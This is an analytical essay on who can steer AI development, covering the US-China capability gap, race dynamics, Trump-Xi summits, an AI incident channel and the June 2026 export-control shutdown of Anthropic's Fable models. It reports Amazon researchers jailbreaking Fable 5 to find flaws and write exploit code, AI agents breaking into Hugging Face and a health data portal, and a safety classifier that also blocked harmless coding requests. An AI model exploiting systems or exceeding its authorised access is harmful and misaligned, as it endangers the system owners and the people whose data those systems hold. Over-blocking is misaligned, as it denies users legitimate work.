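# Who can steer AI development in a divided world: national leaders, governments, companies and research compared

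## What does steering AI mean, and who is in a position to do it?

Steering AI development means changing its pace, direction or safeguards from what they would otherwise have been. A government does this when it bans the export of certain chips, and a company does it when it delays a finished model for another month of testing. A ministry that publishes a strategy for what its companies were going to do anyway is not steering. Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

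The systems at issue are general models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, images and computer code and can then write, program, analyse and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models and are usually called frontier developers. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, industry produced over 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025. Adam Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 and American private investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024.

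### From chip design to use

For example, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, relies on chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. These companies decide what a chip can do and, within the law, who gets how many. The US government can limit these choices with export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign buyers. The designers also have hardly any choice of manufacturer, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

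The chips go into data centres. Cloud companies finance and build the centres, while local authorities and power utilities decide whether a site gets permits and electricity. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. But a data centre's owner and user can be on different continents. Chinese developers have long rented capacity elsewhere in Asia, and one of them, Zhipu, allegedly had to delay its releases when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026).

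Anthropic's staff make most decisions about the training run, including the choice of data, the amount of computing power (compute) and the behaviour to reward. The model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of it (pre-training), and then further rounds of practice and reward shape how it answers and acts (post-training). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55% in late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. Zilan Qian cites these figures for another purpose in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, but they also mean that a rule covering only one giant pre-training run would now miss most of what shapes a model.

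In testing, the next stage, the developer again largely decides which tests to run, what counts as a bad result, and whether a bad result stops the release. Outsiders see only part of this. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish capability scores, but reporting on safety and related benchmarks remains spotty, and independent tests do not always confirm the developers' claims.

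Anthropic also chooses when and in what form to release a model. It sells access to Claude over the internet and keeps the trained parameters on its own servers, so it can add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published model parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter such an open-weight model, and Moonshot cannot withdraw it.

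After a model is released, customers decide whether to use it. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report. The San Francisco start-up Polsia moved most of its work to a model from Shanghai's MiniMax and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. Governments are also customers, and they can pressure companies in ways other customers can't. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time.

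The developer makes nearly all the choices that shape how a model behaves, but it depends on chip firms, landlords and governments to make a model at all.

### Four levers, and the idea of a leverage point

A lever here means a way of steering AI development that an identifiable actor controls. Four kinds of actor control the most important levers.

Heads of government can personally meet rivals, sign orders, appoint people and make public statements that lead officials and executives to change their plans. Administrations, meaning government departments and agencies, use their legal powers to write export rules, buy technology, investigate and prosecute. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, divides what a state can do into direct control and indirect influence. Direct control is mainly through regulation,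 while indirect influence, for example through competition law, affects how much power private firms have and how few of them hold it. Companies control training, testing and release. Some are also platforms, which supply the chips, cloud computing or access to users that other companies depend on.

Targeted research is work on a specific safety problem whose solution would change what everybody else can do. Two such problems are alignment, which is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and verification, which is checking that the other party to an agreement is keeping it. Unlike national leaders, governments and companies, researchers who solve either problem have no power to make anyone use the solution.

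The literature review *Advanced AI governance* also lists standards bodies, international organisations, civil society and the media. It distinguishes the levers an actor holds from the pathways by which others influence that actor. This distinction is useful because a newspaper, for example, seldom holds a lever over AI development but can influence an actor that does.

It has been unclear for some years which of these actors has the most influence. *AI and Geopolitics*, a 2023 paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at the RAND think tank, sketched four possible worlds: American companies lead with little regulation, the US government takes over, China makes a surprise breakthrough, or governments and industry form a worldwide consortium. None of the four fully matches the situation in late 2026. Companies still lead in the United States, but CERRE sees federal policy since 2025 moving towards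 state influence over the whole chain of AI technology. That brings it closer to the Chinese model, where private firms serve state objectives.

An actor with the power to influence AI development still has to know where to apply it. The classic account of where to intervene in a complex system is *Leverage Points* (1999), by the systems analyst Donella Meadows. A leverage point is a place in a complex system, such as a company, an economy or an ecosystem, where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything. Meadows ranked twelve of them by power. Constants and numbers come last. The strength of feedback loops, the flow of information and the rules of the system rank higher, and the system's goal and the mindset behind it rank near the top. The ranking is based on experience with models and organisations rather than on measurement, so it can suggest where to intervene but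 cannot settle disagreements about it. Applied to AI, it would put a change in a compute threshold near the bottom, a duty to report accidents to a rival power higher, and a change in what Washington and Beijing are trying to achieve near the top.

An earlier version of the essay, *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), contains a warning from Meadows's teacher, Jay Forrester of MIT. He found that people often know intuitively where the leverage point is but then push it in the wrong direction.

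### What would count as a good outcome?

People who want to steer AI mostly share four aims. They want humans to keep control of AI systems. They don't want AI to start a war or help anyone kill on a mass scale; Pavel and colleagues name an engineered virus as the extreme case. They don't want any company, government or small group to gain extreme power through AI. Segal worries that a firm with a superintelligent system could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. They also want the benefits to reach most people. These already spread unevenly, and Stanford HAI reports that 61% of people in Singapore use generative AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States.

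These aims conflict in practice. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and must decide whether to publish its parameters. Someone most concerned about mass-casualty misuse wants the company to keep them private, or an administration to forbid publication, because publication can't be undone. Someone most concerned about concentrated power thinks the same restriction favors the few firms that can afford a frontier model, and would prefer competition law and more publication. Polsia's bill shows how much cheap alternatives are worth to a small firm. CERRE describes a related trade-off for the state, in which a concentrated industry is easier to monitor because it has fewer firms, but those firms are also strong enough to capture the government. Research might reduce the conflict, for instance by finding safeguards that still work after outsiders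 alter a published model. Until it does, the best lever depends on which harm someone most wants to prevent.

### How far apart are the United States and China?

The published answers run from almost level to nine months and growing, and much of the disagreement comes from the yardstick.

Stanford HAI calls the gap between American and Chinese models effectively closed and puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. That figure is based on Arena scores, which are chess-style ratings from people who compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which (Fortune, 2026). In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,488 (IT之家, *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026),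 published by the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3% and calls it the lowest on record.

The percentages mean little because such ratings have no natural zero, so only the difference $d$ between two ratings is meaningful. Under the standard formula, voters prefer the higher-rated model with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, or about 85% for a difference of 300 points and about 55% for October's 37 points. The gap in user preference has really narrowed. But as IT之家 cautions, the ratings reflect what users like, and users with everyday questions may not notice which model is ahead on the hardest work.

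Tests of ability show a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models were an average of seven months behind and never closer than four (the data end in December 2025). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months to the lag, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and an estimate that the lag might grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that put the Chinese models somewhat further behind, so part of the difference in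 scores may come from the new method. For anyone who wants to steer AI, a lag in months is more useful than a difference in scores because it shows roughly how long a dangerous capability stays in one country.

The best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the leading open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. Most leading Chinese labs release the weights of their best models, so estimates of the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag largely cover the same models.

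The gap between the United States and China is much wider in resources than in models. Private investment in AI in 2025 reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese figure understates the country's total because it leaves out state guidance funds. The think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the top Chinese labs.

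### How rivalry turns into a race

Two developers, or two countries, might both prefer to spend six more months on testing, but neither can see into the other's laboratories. If only one waits, it falls behind, and a less tested system is still released. So each shortens its tests a little, expects the other to do the same, and shortens them again, until both are running risks that neither wanted. This pressure, called the race dynamic, can arise without recklessness or ill will, because the suspicion that a rival might not wait is enough to cause it.

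People in government and industry have stated this reasoning publicly. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", a remark that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes to argue for more caution. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. El Financiero reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown, but that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing.

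One serious objection, from ChinaTalk, is that the follower's speed depends on the leader's. By IFP's estimate, having 16 times the compute should give American labs a lead of about 13 months, and Chinese labs win back about half of that through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American labs released new models more slowly, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and the lead might shrink by less than the delay. The estimate is based on little evidence. ChinaTalk also accepts that direct limits on American compute would take away a chunk of the lead.

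Qian's objection is about motive. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for them to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If the fear of losing does not fall as the lead grows, then speeding up now to allow a slowdown later is an example of what Forrester described, pushing the right leverage point in the wrong direction. A sceptic could reply that officials have never had a lead of several years, so how they would respond to one is untested.

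### Five tests for a lever

Five tests allow a comparison of levers as different as a summit, an export rule and a theorem. They assess what a lever can do once its holder wants to use it. Willingness is a separate matter, and CERRE rightly speaks of state control only where a state is both willing and able to exercise it.

*Reach* means who a lever constrains. Anthropic's decision to delay a model constrains Anthropic itself, while the Commerce Department's rental rules limit data centres across Asia and, through them, developers in China.

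*Speed* is the time from decision to effect. A company can postpone a release in an afternoon. Pavel and colleagues expected governments to keep lagging behind, because policymaking is slow and governments cannot pay enough to compete for scarce talent.

*Durability* is how hard the effect is to reverse. US federal policy changed course when the Trump administration replaced Biden's, although California and New York passed laws close to the earlier approach. Quick measures are often easy to undo, but publishing a model's parameters, which takes minutes, is permanent.

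*Knowledge* is whether the holder knows what to do. Segal argues that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, which leaves governments open to surprise. But knowing what to do takes more than technical knowledge, since a lab may understand its model very well and have little idea how the Chinese government would interpret a pause.

*Independence* is how far an actor can use its lever without the cooperation of others. Anthropic cannot train without chips that TSMC makes, an export control is only partly effective unless foreign data centres comply, and a new alignment method has no effect until a developer uses it in a training run.

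## How much can a head of government change in person?

Of the five tests, a head of government does best on speed. On 9 October 2025 China announced new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and much electronics. Three weeks later Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the controls. In return, the United States put off for a year a new export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Officials prepared this exchange but did not have the authority to make it.

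A president can also settle a dispute between his own agencies. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as having favoured selling American chips to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as having been more hawkish. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". Bessent played down the split the same day, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

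In China a leader's word also gives officials permission to act. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Business Standard's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran deal* lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and farm purchases among the results, but nothing on AI. Chinese officials could still cite whatever the two presidents had said to each other about AI. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to implement the "important consensus" on AI that the two had reached (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026).

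So leaders clearly have the power to decide. It is harder to show that a different leader would have decided differently.

### What happens when a leader dies

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth, using data since the Second World War. They compared growth just before and just after 57 leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The comparison is fair because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Comparing growth under successive leaders in general would be misleading, since a recession can bring down a government.

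They compared the five years on either side of each death. The question was not whether growth rose, since a bad leader can follow a good one as easily as the reverse, but whether it shifted by more than the country's usual ups and downs. In its simplest form the test statistic is

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left(\bar g_i^{\text{after}}-\bar g_i^{\text{before}}\right)^2}{2\sigma_i^2/5}$$

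where $N$ is the number of deaths, $\bar g_i$ is average annual growth over a five-year period and $\sigma_i^2$ is the normal year-to-year variance of growth in that country. The denominator is the variance that chance alone would give to the difference between two five-year averages. If leaders make no difference, $J$ should be about one.

Jones and Olken estimated that a one-standard-deviation change in leader quality changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is a very large effect if it lasts for a decade. The effect came from autocracies, where fewer people can stop a leader. Mao Zedong's death in 1976 is one of the autocratic cases. They could not detect an effect in democracies.

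Taken at face value, this means that who governs China matters more than who governs the United States. That reading is too simple for AI, because an American president has much more freedom in diplomacy and export rules than in managing the economy.

The null result for democracies probably understates how much Trump can steer AI. A leader's death also changes the goals, habits and staff at the top of government for years, whereas steering AI often depends on one decision.

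### Why any leader might do much the same

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic opposing view in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own security, and this pressure makes very different leaders behave alike. On this view, the AI race would continue under a new president in either country.

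Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, expects summits to bring no substantive change in US-China relations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. At a panel that VOA covered, he explained that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

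Technology limits leaders too. Trump can stop a sale of chips, but he conceded on 20 November that China would then make its own.

The structural view explains well why Trump and Xi keep competing. It explains less well whether they have a hotline for accidents while they compete, and much of what leaders can contribute comes through decisions of that kind.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit on AI that American and Chinese leaders had stated together, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and it required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. Biden and Xi had also arranged a dialogue on AI between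 their governments in 2023, which met once, in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a new AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry announced both but used "AI" instead of "SI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese side still writes "AI" and uses the new term only when reporting Trump's remarks.

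The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

The incident channel is meant to keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar hit a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to work out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not attacked on purpose.

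A line alone would not solve this. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that each government would first need rules obliging its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise the American official on the line might know no more than the Chinese one. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and probably hire technical staff. The September announcements did not specify what counts as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market crash?) or who sits at each end, two questions that Stephen Wu, an investor, raises.

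Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), includes no such exchange. In it, Xi calls for communication and coordination to prevent the security risks of AI and keep AI "always under human control", and Trump calls for more cooperation on super intelligence. The only new joint result is a promise to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

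The American claims go further, but officials made them in spoken remarks. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He then put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second could let the drone choose by itself as long as a general had ordered the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

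| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Written | Written |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Written | Written |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | Written | Written |
| Humans in major military operations (November 2026) | Spoken, by Bessent | Only a general line on human control of AI |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Spoken, by Trump | Only a general line on coordination |

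Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Leaders often say more in private than their officials want to publish, and Xi's line on human control is compatible with what Bessent said. But a Chinese general would not find the commitment in the Chinese account, and a later American president could easily deny that it existed. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin made the same day doesn't include the commitment either. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists its four points as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear war.

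### What Trump means by guardrails

Trump's public remarks on limiting AI shifted within a day in November. In September he had resisted curbs while Xi urged safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). On 19 November in Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The next day in Washington, he said that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated.

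These positions are more compatible than they first seem. Trump objects to rules that a wider group of countries would write, and that objection does not cover a bargain between two presidents. He also regards the United States and China as the only leading players, and said in the same press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes that line from CBS News. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade economist quoted by the newspaper, concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage.

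The reason for the change in November is less clear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. KJZZ points to growing technology outages in the United States, which led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. If Chan is right, a strong Chinese model might end the shift. If the outages mattered more, another accident could push Trump further in the same direction.

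### How close Reagan and Gorbachev came

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came much closer than this to a large agreement when they met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev arrived with a proposal to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove both countries' medium-range missiles from Europe. By the second afternoon they were trading offers to abolish all ballistic missiles, or all strategic weapons, within ten years. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate every nuclear weapon, and Gorbachev replied that they could do that.

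Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to shoot down missiles, partly from space. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its work to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused and offered instead to share the finished system. Gorbachev did not believe him, and said the Americans would not even share milking machines.

Both men also cited people at home. Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up the programme. Gorbachev said Moscow would take him for a fool if he let the Americans test in space. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, later judged that confining the programme to the laboratory for ten years would have done it little harm. If he was right, what would have been the largest disarmament agreement in history failed over a minor restriction that a better-informed president might have accepted.

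Even if Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to abolish ballistic missiles, the deal might not have held. The American military chiefs soon warned Reagan that abolishing them in ten years carried high risks, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, flew to Camp David to defend nuclear deterrence. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying an agreement on medium-range missiles to one on missile defence, and in December the two leaders signed the narrower INF Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and it lasted until Trump withdrew from it in 2019.

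The Reykjavik summit supports both the view that individual leaders matter and the view that structural forces constrain them. Ordinary negotiators would hardly have discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but fear of an unproven technology in which the rival was ahead was enough to prevent an agreement. The same kind of fear could easily block an agreement on AI.

### The people at home who can say no

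Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) explains why leaders consider people outside the room when they negotiate. It describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. At the first, the negotiators bargain with each other. At the second, each has to win acceptance at home from a parliament, an army, a ministry or an industry. Acceptance need not involve a formal vote, since an agency that quietly fails to carry out an agreement has also rejected it.

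Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a country's win-set. A deal is possible only if the two sets overlap:

$$W_{\text{US}}\cap W_{\text{China}}\neq\varnothing$$

Suppose that Washington and Beijing are negotiating a deadline for reporting AI accidents, that Congress will accept no more than 24 hours, and that the Chinese security services want at least 72 to make sure a report reveals no secrets. The presidents might both be happy with 48 hours, but that is outside both countries' win-sets. They could still reach a deal by changing another term. For example, they could first require only a warning without details, which the security services might allow within 24 hours.

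Putnam also argued that a small win-set makes agreement less likely but can help a negotiator, who can say truthfully that his parliament would never accept more. A leader can also break a promise against his will, which Putnam called involuntary defection. A cautious rival will consider that risk before making any concession in return.

The danger is visible on the American side. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft the latest curbs, sat beside Trump as he called Xi his friend. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Democrats in the Congress that convenes in January would press for strict controls on high-end chips. Xi therefore has reason to doubt any promise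 by Trump to relax the controls, even a sincere one. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advises Beijing to "negotiate night and day" with the friendly parts of Trump's team, which amounts to joining the second level of bargaining, within the American side.

The constraints on Xi are harder to see. Jones and Olken's results suggest they are looser, but he too needs ministries to carry out what he agrees to. His Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures in the week he welcomed Trump.

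The incident channel passed easily on both levels because, as announced, it requires almost nothing of anyone at home. A channel that worked would require American companies to report their accidents to a government that might tell China about them, and Chinese companies to report theirs to a government that might tell the United States. Trump and Xi could agree to that quickly, but they would then need laws or orders, agencies to enforce them and companies that comply. An American president can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement rather than a treaty, but his successor can drop it just as easily.

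In Putnam's model, the more a failure to agree would hurt people at home, the more kinds of agreement they will accept, which gives leaders more options. A serious accident could therefore improve the chances of a deal more than another friendly summit would, provided that neither side mistakes the accident for an attack.

Trump and Xi may soon have another chance to talk. The G20, a group of the largest economies, meets on 14 and 15 December at a resort near Miami that Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). On 4 December Trump would not say who would represent China, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said in a speech in Florida that Xi would come, but it included no confirmation from Beijing. If Xi attends,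 the two will meet less than four weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January.

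## What can the US government make AI companies do?

The US government can make an American company withdraw a model within hours, as it did in June 2026. It has much less power to make a company test, train or design a model in a particular way. No federal statute covers that directly, so officials use laws that Congress wrote for weapons, factories and false advertising.

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviews the tools that existing law gave the US government. For each tool, it describes the legal basis and past uses, then assesses how plausibly it could be used on AI. The review appeared twenty months before ChatGPT, and presidents have since tried some of these powers on the companies that build general models.

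### Powers that Congress wrote for other purposes

The government's mildest tool is procurement, its own buying. An order Trump signed in July 2025 requires language models sold to federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. A company that dislikes such terms can decline to sell, but refusing the government can be expensive. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). Such a label can also cost a company business with defence contractors. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls Anthropic's label legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and the company was still fighting it in court in June.

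The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more forceful. It lets the president order a company to accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other customers, as Trump did in 2020 when he told General Motors to make ventilators. It also lets the government demand information from industry. Joe Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report any training run above $10^{26}$ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act could probably make a cloud company reserve computing power for the Pentagon. It is much less suited to making a company stop work, since its purpose is to get things made. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that cites Reuters, reported that Trump declined in June 2026 to rule out using the Act against Anthropic, though he doubted that he would need it soon.

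A 1977 law lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to stop certain cloud services to Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the law a poor fit for AI models. It exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the closest existing emergency order covers foreign technology entering the United States, not technology leaving it.

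Consumer protection law covers business at home too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and its remedies can affect the product itself. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In such an investigation, the FTC can force companies to hand over documents and force executives to testify. The investigation cannot set a safety standard for the industry, and a company that misled nobody and harmed no consumer may have little to fear from it.

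Under competition law, the FTC and the Justice Department can block mergers and sue monopolists, which usually takes several years. The same law can also hinder safety efforts. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat that as an illegal restriction of supply. A joint slowdown would be much less risky legally if Congress authorised it.

Officials had used export controls on AI mainly to limit chip sales. In June 2026, these controls also turned out to be the fastest way to stop a model.

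### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with the administration's refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

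A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

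The government then took about a day to act. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and that officials gave no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An administration official said that officials had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. The company kept the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter signed by Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off Fable's users.

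Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The two sides still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that it made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known flaws. The company later reported that all eight of the other models it tested could do the exploit task, including Kimi K2.7 from China's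 Moonshot. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it. If Anthropic is right, Lutnick removed a capability that users could still get from a Chinese company outside his authority.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings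 about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Lutnick's letter tied his decision to commitments like these, DW reported, citing Reuters. The government also had reason to settle, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

The episode also affected OpenAI. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The request was hard to refuse because a competitor had lost its best product two weeks earlier. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

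### Was the order legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation normally needed for a new rule. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment for China, according to Just Security, but it had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

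The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

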